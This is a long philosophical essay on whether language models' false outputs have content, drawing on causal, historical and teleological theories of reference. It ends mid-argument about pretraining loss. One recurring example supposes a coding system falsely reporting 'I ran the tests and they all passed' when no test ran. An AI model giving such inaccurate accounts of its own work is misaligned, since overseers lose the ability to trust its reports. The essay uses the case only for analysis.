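# The content of false assertions by language models and the definition of hallucination

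## What it is for a language model's sentence to be false

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and some of that text is false. It may credit a theorem to the wrong mathematician, cite an article that nobody wrote, or report work that was never done. Such output is usually called *hallucination*, although researchers define the word in several conflicting ways. Most people who use the word assume that the output is mistaken about something. A sentence can be mistaken only if it already says something definite. Philosophers call what a sentence says its *content*, and they disagree about where content comes from and whether a language model's output has any.

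Most of the theories in this dispute are older than language models. Philosophers built them to explain how human thoughts and words can be about things, and how a thought about something can still be wrong.

### How a model produces text

The network in a language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of text. At each position in the text, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the penalty.

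Truth does not appear in this formula. Making the words of a training sentence more probable lowers the penalty whether the sentence is true or false. Truth matters indirectly, because where most texts are right about something, a network that predicts text well will tend to give true sentences about it a high probability.

Developers then train the model further on feedback. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as a reward. In another, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code. Both kinds of feedback can reward truth more directly than next-word prediction does, but only to the extent that the person or program judging the answer can recognise it.

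The software generates text by picking the next token at random according to the network's probabilities (usually adjusted to favour the more likely tokens), adding it to the sequence and repeating. The same weights can therefore yield a true answer on one run and a false one on the next. Many systems also have tools. When the network's output contains a request in a set format, a surrounding program runs a web search or some code and adds the result to the text the network uses for its next predictions. A request to run a test and a sentence reporting that a test ran are both strings of tokens, but only the request makes the surrounding program do anything.

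Content could belong to either the printed sentence or the network's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way from input to probabilities. A theory that works for one may fail for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes derived meaning, which a sign such as "%" has because people collectively use it with that meaning, from underived meaning, which human thoughts supposedly have without depending on such use. Printed English words had a public use long before any language model existed. Nobody uses activations to say anything, so if they have content, it must come from something other than such use.

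*Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i*, an online dialogue about interpretability research, draws the same distinction. Suppose a model outputs "Santa exists". Steve, one of the two speakers, accepts that people can call this a hallucination, but only relative to their own understanding, much as a false line in Wikipedia misrepresents the world through its readers. The output may be a perfectly good prediction of the next token.

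### Three false outputs

Three examples will recur, because they put pressure on different theories.

Example A is the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses it to argue that a model's words may refer to real things. The sentence is false because it credits the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved. The theorem is roughly that any consistent and mechanically listable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable.

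Example B cites an article that does not exist, though the authors and journal may be real and the title may sound just like their work. The citation is naturally read as claiming that these people published an article with this title in this journal. On that reading it is false, because there is no such article. If the citation instead works like a name, it names nothing, and a further sentence such as "this article shows that the drug is safe" may be false or may fail to say anything complete. Any theory that ties content to causes has trouble here, since an article that nobody wrote has never caused anything. Such theories have the same trouble explaining human thoughts about Santa Claus.

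Example C is the sentence "I ran the tests and they all passed", produced by a system that writes software when no test had run. The sentence joins two claims, and the false claim about running the tests is enough to make the whole sentence false, even if the code is flawless and would have passed every test. "I" could refer to the network or to the network together with its surrounding program, but the sentence is false either way, since neither ran anything. Unlike the other two examples, this one is about the system's own recent actions, which are normally recorded.

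### Content, truth and assertion

The *content* of a sentence or an internal state is how it represents things as being, whether or not they are that way. Its *truth condition* is how things would have to be for it to be true, and its *truth value* is whether it is true or false. Content is more than truth value, since Examples A and C are both false but differ in content.

Whether a sentence is true or false depends partly on what its words stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates a standard account of this with two sentences, one naming Barack Obama as the 44th president of the United States and the other naming John McCain. They differ in truth value because the two names stand for different men. The rest of the sentence corresponds to a function that takes an object and returns "true" or "false". In example A, the function for "proved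 that arithmetic is incomplete" returns "true" for Gödel and "false" for Peano. The sentence is therefore false only if "Peano" stands for Peano. If the name in the model's output stood for Gödel, the same string of letters would be true, and if it stood for nobody, the function would have no input.

Truth is one kind of satisfaction. The philosopher John Searle held that beliefs, desires and intentions all have *conditions of satisfaction*. According to the course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a belief is satisfied if and only if it is true, a desire if and only if it is fulfilled, and an intention if and only if it is carried out. Likewise, an order is satisfied when someone obeys it. A review of *Intentionality* (1984), Searle's book on the subject, explains that the content of a state determines its conditions of satisfaction, while the kind of state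 determines its *direction of fit*, that is, whether the state should match the world or the world should match the state.

In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective's list has butter on it, the mistake is in the list. The instruction "run the tests" and the report "I ran the tests" differ in the same way. If the system runs no tests, it has failed to carry out the instruction, but the report itself is wrong.

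This is why falsity is a property of *assertions*. To assert something is to claim that it is the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021). Someone can ask whether there is beer in the fridge, wish there were some, or order someone to put one there without claiming that there is any. The logician Gottlob Frege similarly distinguished judging a content to be true from merely entertaining it. A model that prints example A as a line in a play has not put it forward as true. Here, a model's "assertion" means an output put forward as true, whether or not the model believes it or intends anything by it.

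### Why a false sentence needs content that does not depend on its truth

Whether a belief that today is sunny is true depends on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that it depends just as much on the belief's content. The same weather could make that belief true and a belief that today is hot false.

Whatever gives a sentence its content must leave that content in place when the world doesn't match it. Otherwise, a sentence that failed to match the world would have no content, and so could not be false. A representation whose content doesn't match the world is a *misrepresentation*, and many philosophers think that nothing counts as a representation unless it could misrepresent.

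Philosophers call the meaning of signs such as smoke *natural meaning*, and it cannot be false. If smoke in a forest means fire, then there is a fire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether she is ill or well. A model's outputs have a lot of natural meaning. An invented citation is good evidence that the training text contained many citations of that form, and an engineer who draws this conclusion makes no error. So the citation must be false because of another kind of content.

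A string of words can also be neither true nor false because it has no content. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with a contrast borrowed from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the shape of example A, while a friend, Luke, texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong about Peano, but the ants have made no claim, and a passer-by who reads one into their trail has supplied it. If a model's output is as meaningless as the trail, it is a mistake to call it false, and the complaint against example A has to be something else. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the position in its title.

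A theory of content must therefore explain both why something has content at all, which separates Luke from the ants, and why it has one content rather than another. The second is hard to explain without making error impossible.

### The cow at night and the disjunction problem

Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Intuitively, an inner state that means *horse* has occurred in response to something that is not a horse. A simple causal theory cannot describe the case in that way. In *causal theories* of content, a state is about whatever stands in the right causal relation to it, and in the simplest version any regular cause will do. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, derives the trouble roughly as follows:

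1. Let S be the inner state, and suppose that S means whatever kinds of thing regularly cause it.
2. Horses regularly cause S.
3. In poor light, cows cause S as well, and not by a freak accident: any sufficiently horse-like cow would do it.
4. By the supposition in step 1, S does not mean *horse*. It means *horse or cow at night*.
5. The animal outside is a horse or a cow at night.
6. So S is correct, and the observer has made no mistake.

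Nothing in the argument depends on cows. Let C be the set of things that can cause S, and let E be the set of things to which S correctly applies. An error is a case in which something in C but outside E causes S. The simple theory makes E identical with C, so no such case can exist. Each new mistake just adds another "or" to the meaning, which gives the *disjunction problem* its name. ("A or B" is a disjunction.)

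The problem also arises when nobody misidentifies anything. Boghossian notes that one thought can cause another, so a thought about platypuses may cause a thought about cows. The simple theory would then make the symbol for cows mean *cow or platypus-thought*. This is a side case for people but the normal case for a model trained only on text, because the immediate causes of its activations are tokens rather than horses or cows. An activation might be caused by "horse", "mare", or a question about what knights rode. A causal theory has to explain why that activation should mean *horse* and not *the word "horse" or a question about knights*.

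Researchers who try to work out what the parts of a network represent face this problem in practice. Suppose they find an activation pattern in an image model that appears for horses and also for some cows at night. It could be a horse detector that sometimes goes wrong, or an accurate detector of horses and night-time cows. *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* points out that correlations between activations and inputs cannot show which description is right, because both fit the same correlations. A pattern that seems to represent several things may therefore represent only one and sometimes activate by mistake.

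A causal theorist has to find a property that the meaning-fixing causes have and the others lack, and define it without using "means", "refers" or any equivalent. Otherwise the theory would assume what it is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no agreed solution and that the proposed ones are repeatedly suspected of presupposing meaning. Appealing to the fact that "horse" already means horse in English may not avoid the problem for a model's printed sentences. Many causal theorists think that public words get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them. If they are right, the theory still has to explain how the thoughts of the model's readers get their meaning.

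### Being false and being able to find out

Three questions about an output are easy to confuse: what determines its content, whether it is true, and whether the system that produced it could find out if it is true.

People can agree about what a sentence means and disagree about why it means that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two anthropologists, one who describes a community's table manners and one who asks what makes those the community's manners. Saying that example A is about Peano describes its meaning. Theories disagree about whether the history of the name, the workings of the network, or the habits of readers explains that meaning.

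Once we know a sentence's content, we can usually determine whether it is true without looking inside the model. We can check example A against the history of logic, example B by searching the journal's back issues, and example C against the log of tool requests.

An assertion can be true or false even if the system has no way to find out which. "An even number of swallows flew over Cuneo on the day Peano was born" has a clear truth condition, but nobody can check it now. An assertion is *checkable* for a system if the system has an available operation whose outcome depends on whether the assertion is true and can change what the system does next. Suppose we give the network in example B a library search in one case and no tools in the other. The citation is false in both cases. With the search, the system can look for the article and will normally find nothing, because the article does not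 exist. Without it, the system can generate more text about the article, but that text depends on whether the article exists only through whatever traces real articles left in training.

The operation available to the system also matters. In example C, running the tests now would show whether the code passes them, but not whether anyone ran them earlier. To check that, the system would need access to its own log.

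Some views make content depend on checking. The verificationists, in the early twentieth century, held that a sentence is meaningful only if experience could show it to be true or false. Similarly, one reader's comment on *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* suggests that a horse response to a cow is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. An observer who thinks the torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches may have a state that means *horse or cow at night*. The philosopher Mark Bickhard goes further and holds that a system can have representations only if it can itself detect errors in them. On such views, taking away a tool could change what a system's internal states are about, as well as its chances of catching a mistake.

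## Reference inherited from the history of words

Example A is false only if the name "Peano" in it stands for Giuseppe Peano. A model trained on text has had no contact with Peano, but people now alive can make false claims about him without having met him either. The usual explanation is the *causal theory of reference*, on which a word stands for a thing because of the history that connects them. Several philosophers argue that the words in a model's output share this history.

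### How people refer to things they know nothing about

On an older theory, each name comes with a description and refers to whatever fits it. Mandelkern and Linzen give a counterexample in which Luke texts that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose Luke first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article, which said that Peano proved the result in 1931. Everything substantive that Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel instead, so on the description theory his "Peano" should refer to Gödel and his message should be true. But Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the message is about Peano and is false. The description theory wrongly counts Luke's mistake as true, as the simple causal theory did with the mistake about the cow at night.

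The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a different picture, which Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) divides into two parts. Someone first *fixes* the reference of a name, either by pointing at its bearer or by stipulating that it will stand for whatever fits a certain description. Speakers then *transmit* the name to one another. Someone who once heard of Richard Feynman in a marketplace can refer to him even if they don't remember who mentioned him and can't tell him from another physicist.

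Kripke added the condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water", but the word on Earth referred to H2O and the word on Twin Earth referred to XYZ, because those were the liquids in each word's history. Putnam also noted that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the sentence is still false, partly because speakers defer to experts about what "beech"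 refers to.

In all these cases, speakers can talk about a thing even when they are ignorant of it or wrong about it, as a theory of false assertions requires.

### Extending the chain to a language model

A common argument against reference in language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of the symbols does not determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories. People wrote "Peano" in the training text to refer to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that fact. Luke has no access to it either, since he thinks the name leads back to whoever proved incompleteness. If a model trained on the same one-line article produces example A, its lack of information about Peano is no more of an obstacle to referring to him than Luke's is.

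This removes an objection but doesn't establish that models' words refer, nor do Mandelkern and Linzen claim that it does. The chain must also continue through the model in the right way, which they think depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They count its mostly ordinary use of words as some evidence that it does. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to converse through it. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about models because Izzy is human and readers will assume that he has intentions.

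The main difficulty is whether models have the intentions that reference may require. Mandelkern and Linzen think a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to follow the community's use, of the kind small children have, and they leave open whether models have it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that models lack it.

Koch assumes that models have no intentions at all and argues that their names refer anyway:

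1. The purpose of Kripke's condition is to guarantee continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, and so to rule out cases like the aardvark.
2. Once people have learned a name, they mostly use it automatically. It keeps its reference as long as they do not intend to use it differently.
3. When a speaker first acquires a name, something has to secure continuity. In people, an intention does this.
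4. In a language model, the design does it, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them.
5. So names in the model's output keep the reference they had in those texts.

Koch extends the argument to words for kinds. People can introduce "gold" by pointing to samples and applying the word to anything of the same kind, and others can then pass it on like a name. Koch thinks the same holds for many social terms, such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball).

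### Whether training preserves the chain

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) rejects step 4. On this view, training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Counting how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy does not make someone a participant in a conversation with Kant, and the count would be the same whether or not Kant meant anything.

Wheeler's evidence includes ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. These are weak evidence because, according to one of the quoted answers, such explanations come from public documents and not from introspection. According to another, the model's internal vector for "Botticelli" inherits its shape from people's use of the name, a view closer to Koch's position than to Wheeler's.

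The comparison with counting is more serious, but there is a good reply. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) points out that a photocopier doesn't process sentences as sentences either. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. The paper calls this *derivative* reference, because the copy has it only through a causal connection to a word that an agent wrote. Koch's *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* similarly replies to Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that step 4 is about what developers built models to do, not whether models and people process words alike.

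Models do more than copy, however, so Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning. They compare two simple programs:

- One program draws single words at random from a body of text. It might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would be a copy of a meaningful word, but the sentence would be an accident and, in their judgement, would mean nothing.
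- The other takes an existing sentence and replaces the name in it with another name. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentence it started from.

They suggest that what matters is whether a system is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text, meaning whether someone could understand the text by the conventions of the language. As a rough test, they ask whether intelligible training text would reliably lead to intelligible output, and gibberish to gibberish. Language models pass this test, but a program that counts the word "and" fails, because it outputs a number whether or not the text is intelligible.

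This account allows for frequent errors, because a sentence can be intelligible without being true. If a model often gets Shakespeare's date of birth wrong, its sentences are still about Shakespeare.

### Reference through the designers' intentions

Wheeler agrees that a model's output can be true or false, but explains this by what its designers intended. When a bank's computer sends an e-mail to "Samuel", the name can refer to one particular customer, although nobody at the bank was thinking of him. A thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" is true if that is the temperature, because its makers built it to state the temperature. Wheeler holds that developers likewise build language models to give true and relevant answers. On this view, if a network identical to a trained one came together by accident, none of its output would be true.

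Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for accounts of this kind. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds an identical model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. More plausibly, "Peano" would refer to the same man in both models' outputs, though the teams' purposes could affect whether an output counts as an assertion, since only the chatbot's makers meant its output to inform anyone.

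A purpose also does not determine which man that is. Wheeler suggests that a model treats names roughly as descriptions, which it uses to work out who is meant. But then the problem of Luke returns, because if the training text were wrong about Peano in every respect, the description associated with his name would fit someone else or nobody, and the model could no longer say anything false about Peano. So design intentions can help explain why an output is supposed to be true, but an account of names still seems to need the chain.

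### What a word's history does not settle

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not ground its reference, even for people. To explain why one thing happened *rather than* another, we need to cite a difference between them. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because the word's past included H2O and no XYZ. But it cannot explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H2O that people called "water" also contained oxygen, so both were equally part of the word's history.

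Deferring to chemists does not obviously help. Chemists may apply "water" only to pure H2O in some scientific settings, but they also ask for a glass of water. Even in the laboratory, what counts as water depends on the experiment, since an isotope-sensitive study needs a stricter standard than a warm water bath. Something other than the history of the word has to determine which of these uses the rest of us defer to.

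The same difficulty arises for names. The chain of uses behind "Peano" leads back to a baby, but it leads equally to the baby's face, so the chain alone doesn't determine which of them the name refers to.

Ostertag argues convincingly that history alone is not enough to fix what a word refers to. But the argument applies equally to human words, which do refer, so it does not show that a model's words fail to refer. Something besides history must pick out H2O and the whole person. An obvious candidate is what the people who introduced the word had in mind, such as a liquid or a child. If they fixed what the word refers to at the start, later users could inherit that reference without fixing it again.

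Ostertag stresses that Kripke's theory would still require an intention to preserve reference at each link. He accepts that models' outputs could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other people's use. The disagreement is therefore about whether design can take the place of intention, as Koch claims.

Koch's claim is most plausible for names with one prominent bearer. "Tom Jones" is the name of a singer, a lyricist and the hero of a novel, and many less famous people share their names with dozens of others. Designing a model to continue existing uses of words does not determine which use a particular output continues. Mandelkern and Linzen think context can often settle this. For example, the surrounding words or the model's internal vectors may make it clear whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. But if a model produces a biography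 that mixes the lives of three people called John Smith, there may be no fact as to which of them it misdescribes. In an earlier version of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models' reference may be indeterminate to some degree, and add that human reference probably is too.

### Words that the chain does not reach

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give a reason to want models' words to refer, which is that if "Peano" in a generated biography stood for nobody, we could not say which parts of the biography were true. They allow that the argument from history applies to names and words for natural kinds but object to extending it further. It is hard to say what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to, if not to concepts in people's minds. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and a language model has no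 obvious location.

Koch's extension to social terms answers part of this, but not the point about "here" and "us". Example C begins with "I", and the history of that word does not lead back to the system that produced the sentence. A speaker inherits a rule, roughly that "I" stands for whoever is speaking. To apply the rule, we have to decide what the speaker is. This would matter in example C if the surrounding program had run the tests without any request from the network.

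Baggio and Murphy also object that models process tokens, which need not be units that could have a history of use. For example, one tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". Lederman and Mahowald's account can handle this objection. A photocopier reproduces meaningful words without working word by word, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that a program that works letter by letter can also produce meaningful words, provided it is reliably sensitive to the fact that the letters in its training text form words.

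Baggio and Murphy's deepest objection is to the causal theory itself. They are *internalists*, who hold that words are instructions to systems in the mind, and that people, not words on their own, refer to things. In their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and the difference lies in what happens in the reader's mind. They may well be right about how readers understand the message, but whether Luke made a false claim doesn't seem to depend on his reader. Luke is still wrong about Peano even if I wrongly suspect that a virus wrote the message.

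Baggio and Murphy still want to judge models' outputs as true or false. They propose that an output is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words refer. A model's summary of physics papers can then be about electrons and contain false statements about them. This works for practical purposes, but it doesn't explain how the model's sentence comes to have the content that a person's sentence would have.

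### Names that the model makes up

A chain can only pass on a name that already exists. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give some facts about them. The model produced the name "Marion Starlight" for someone born in the 18th century, involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, although nobody in the training text had used it for him. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts. No earlier writer can have referred to those parts, because they did not exist yet.

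They call this the *novel reference problem*. If all of a model's reference were derivative, the new names would have to get theirs from some person, and Lederman and Mahowald argue against each candidate:

- **People who gave feedback in training.** Models that never received such feedback can probably do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** This faces the objection about the two teams.
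- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random process could have produced the same prompt, and the name would seem to refer just as well.
- **The reader.** If readers could give words meaning simply by learning from them, then a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably preceded rain would be saying "rain".

They conclude that the problem is some evidence that models have intentions of their own, at least on an undemanding view of intentions. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the alternative view that the invented names do not refer to anything.

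In Kripke's theory, a description can also fix the reference of a name. Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name this way. But the description would have to fit only one person, and much of what the model said about Marion Starlight also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day as Robespierre. Fixing reference by description also limits how the model can be wrong about the person named. If the model had said that Starlight was born in the 17th century, and the description included this, the name would refer to nobody, but we would want to say that the model was wrong about Robespierre.

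Evidence that the model had selected Robespierre before producing the new name would support the view that the name refers to him. Such evidence would concern causes inside the network, which theories of internal content try to explain. The example also complicates Koch's argument. A model that can rename Robespierre on request can depart from existing uses of names, so its design does not guarantee continuity in every case.

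### Fabricated citations

In example B, the model made up a title, and there is no article for it to refer to. Koch describes a similar case in which someone utters the random name "Buguhajorishka" and a person with that name happens to exist. The speaker has not referred to that person, because nothing connects the two. By the same reasoning, if an article with exactly the invented title turned up in an archive, the model's title would still not refer to it.

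The citation can still be false if we read it as a claim about what its authors published. Their names and the journal's name do have histories, and the claim combines them in a new and mistaken way, like "Plato was born in 1564". (If the article turned up in the archive after all, the claim would be true by luck.)

A more general principle supports this reading. Yudkowsky suggests in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) that a statement can be true or false only if it is about things we can find by tracing causal links from ourselves, either forward or backward. For example, a spaceship that has passed beyond the observable universe can no longer affect us, but we can trace links back to the shipyard that built it and then forward to the ship. Yudkowsky also considers the claim that particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on a certain day in 2003. The claim is meaningful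 and false because it is about the Sun, even though the cake never existed and so never caused anything. Example B can likewise be about a real journal that does not contain the article.

The principle only limits what statements can be about, and does not determine what any word refers to. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that causation may be a tool that people with limited knowledge use to describe the world, rather than part of the world itself. Mathematics also poses a difficulty for the principle, because numbers do not seem to cause anything, yet it is true that arithmetic is incomplete.

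The causal theory is less helpful with a further sentence such as "This article shows that the drug is safe", because no causal chain connects "this article" to anything. We could read the sentence as also claiming that the article exists, which would make it false, but that reading comes from how English works rather than from the causal theory.

On this theory, an invented citation also differs from a garbled one. Suppose a model's citation derives from a real article but gets two words of the title wrong. The citation may then refer to that article and misdescribe it, much as Luke misdescribes Peano. Another model might produce the same citation by combining common phrases, without drawing on any particular article. Readers could not tell the two apart from the text, and a search of the journal would find no article with that title in either case. To find out which had happened, researchers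 would have to trace how particular training texts influenced the output.

### Reference and the ability to notice a mistake

The causal theory explains how Luke can refer to Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel. It therefore gives us no grounds for thinking that Luke could discover his mistake. A photocopy of example A also refers to Peano and is also false, but a photocopier cannot detect the error.

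The chain that connects a name to its bearer lies in the past, but noticing an error depends on something that can have an effect now. A library search would expose the citation in example B without changing the history of the authors' names. A model may also correct example A without any tool, because training on many texts that credit Gödel with the theorem changed its weights. It might still fail to do so, even though "Peano" and "Gödel" both refer successfully.

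## Content from the causes and functions of internal states

The history of the name "Peano" can explain why a printed sentence is about Peano, but a network's activations have no such history because nobody has used them as words. If an activation is about a horse or a logician, something else must make it so. The usual candidates are its causes and its function. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed theories of this kind to explain the thoughts and perceptions of people and animals. They all had to account for error, as when someone mistakes a cow for a horse at night and a state that means *horse* occurs without a horse.

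### Information and room for error

Dretske started from the way smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that for Dretske a state carries the information that something is so if and only if, under certain background conditions, the state makes it certain. For example, if N is the occurrence of an inner state and F is the presence of a horse, the state carries the information that a horse is present if and only if P(F|N) = 1 under those conditions.

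This makes error impossible. If P(F|N) = 1, the state never occurs without a horse. If a cow sometimes causes it, the probability is below 1, and the state never carried the information that there was a horse.

Other theorists require only that the state N raise the probability of F, so that P(F|N) > P(F). A state can then carry information about horses and still occur when no horse is there, but it also carries information about too many other things. Suppose that a horse stands outside the window on 30% of nights, that on another 5% a cow stands there and looks just like a horse, and that the state occurs on exactly those nights. When it occurs, the probability of a horse rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. But the probability of a *horse or horse-like cow* rises from 0.35 to 1. If the state's content is whatever rises most in probability, then the content is *horse or horse-like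 cow*, and an observer who sees the cow has made no mistake. The weaker condition therefore allows error, which the strict one rules out, but doesn't determine which content the state has.

Dretske tried to explain error by separating learning from later use. On this view, a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of the learning period, and afterwards it can occur without the thing it represents. Someone who learned to recognise horses in daylight can therefore mistake a cow for a horse at night. But a cow seen at night during the learning period would have produced the same state. If that possibility counts, the state never carried the information that a horse was present, and if only actual encounters count, its content depends on which animals the learner happened to see.

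A language model has a clear learning period, but the strict condition is even harder to meet during that period, because words in ordinary text are a poor guide to what is near the writer. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. The word "coconut", for example, is weak evidence that a coconut was nearby.

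### Zebras and painted mules

Fodor tried to pick out the right cause by comparing how the causes depend on one another. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein use, both zebras and cleverly painted mules cause someone to think *zebra*. If zebras stopped causing the thought, painted mules would stop too. But if the person learned to spot the paint, zebras would still cause it. The mules' effect depends on the zebras' effect but not the reverse, which Fodor called *asymmetric dependence*. The thought therefore means *zebra*, and it is a mistake when a painted mule causes it. Fodor's account also gives the right answer about the cow at night, which causes the thought *horse* only because horses do.

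In a model trained only on text, the effect of horses on an activation seems to depend on the effect of the word "horse", not the reverse. Horses affect the model only through words, so if the network stopped responding to "horse" and related words, horses would no longer affect it. But if people started using "horse" for cows, the network would still respond to the word. By Fodor's test, the activation therefore appears to mean the word rather than the animal.

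People are in a similar position, since horses affect us only through things like the light that reaches our eyes. A natural reply is that no single pattern of light is essential, because we can recognise a horse from behind, in a drawing or by its neigh. Something similar may be true of models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate machinery put the result into each language. Such a feature doesn't depend on any one word, but it could still mean *text about horses* rather than *horse*, and asymmetric dependence alone doesn't obviously rule that out.

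### Functions that a state can fail to perform

Millikan's theory starts from purposes instead of correlations. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts still exist because the pumping, not the noise, helped earlier animals survive. On the *selected-effects* theory, the function of a heart is to pump blood. A heart that has stopped still has this function but fails to perform it.

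*Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to representation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual system that respond to edges. Evolution favoured these neurons because their activity correlated with real edges. If they fire when there is no edge, they malfunction and so misrepresent. Their content stays the same because it depends on their evolutionary history.

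An internal state can be about something even if it is wrong most of the time. A prey animal that flees from a rustle in the grass loses little if nothing is there, but may die if it ignores a real predator. Natural selection can therefore favour an alarm that is usually false. The alarm is still about predators, because the few occasions when it was right explain why the animal has it.

However, selection leaves some choice about what a state represents. Frogs and toads snap at small dark things that move, and this helped their ancestors because many of those things were flies. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that the frog's task is to catch flies or food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed. On Karen Neander's view, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the toad's perceptual state represents *small, dark, moving object*, so a toad that sees a moving pellet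 has perceived it correctly, even though it gets no food. The same choice arises for language models, with facts in place of flies and text that sounds right in place of small dark things.

### What correlations cannot show about a network

John Wentworth and Steve Petersen apply these ideas to neural networks in their April 2025 dialogue about interpretability research. Suppose an image generator starts from a noisy picture of a cow at night, its horse activation turns on, and it produces a picture of a horse. Correlations alone can't show whether the activation represents "horse" and is wrong here, or represents "horse or cow at night" and is correct.

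Wentworth and Petersen therefore propose looking at what training optimised the activation to do, not just what it does. If training shaped it to respond to horses, it represents horses even when it responds to a cow. Wentworth doubts that this is necessarily the right account of purpose, but unlike correlations, it at least addresses misrepresentation.

One of the good objections from readers of the dialogue was that training may put no pressure on any particular part of a network. A network could recognise objects well with parts that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, submarines and the legs of tarantulas, as long as it had enough of them and combined them properly. Training would keep such a part because it helped the whole network, and there might be no single kind of thing the part was supposed to detect.

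Another objection concerns cases that never came up in training. If the training pictures included no cows at night, training never penalized the activation for responding to them, so it is hard to see the response as a malfunction. One reply appeals to future selection, since someone may later correct the mistake. But many models run with fixed weights, and a mistake that nobody ever corrected would then not count as a mistake. A better reply is that training kept the activation because it responded to horses, not because it responded to cows at night, which were absent from the pictures. That still doesn't settle whether the activation represents *horse* or *horse-shaped thing*, which is the same problem as in the frog case.

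Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection for a network's weights to have functions. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in whichever direction lowers the penalty, but they don't think this difference matters to teleosemantics, and I see no reason to disagree.

 But a standard of success need not be truth, so what matters is what the penalty in training depends on.

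### What next-word prediction rewards

In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, the penalty depends only on which token comes next in the training text. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, and the other 30% give the right one. If the network gives the wrong answer probability q and the right one 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The lowest average penalty is about 0.61 (with natural logarithms), at q = 0.7. A network that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 3.23, and training would push it towards the wrong answer.

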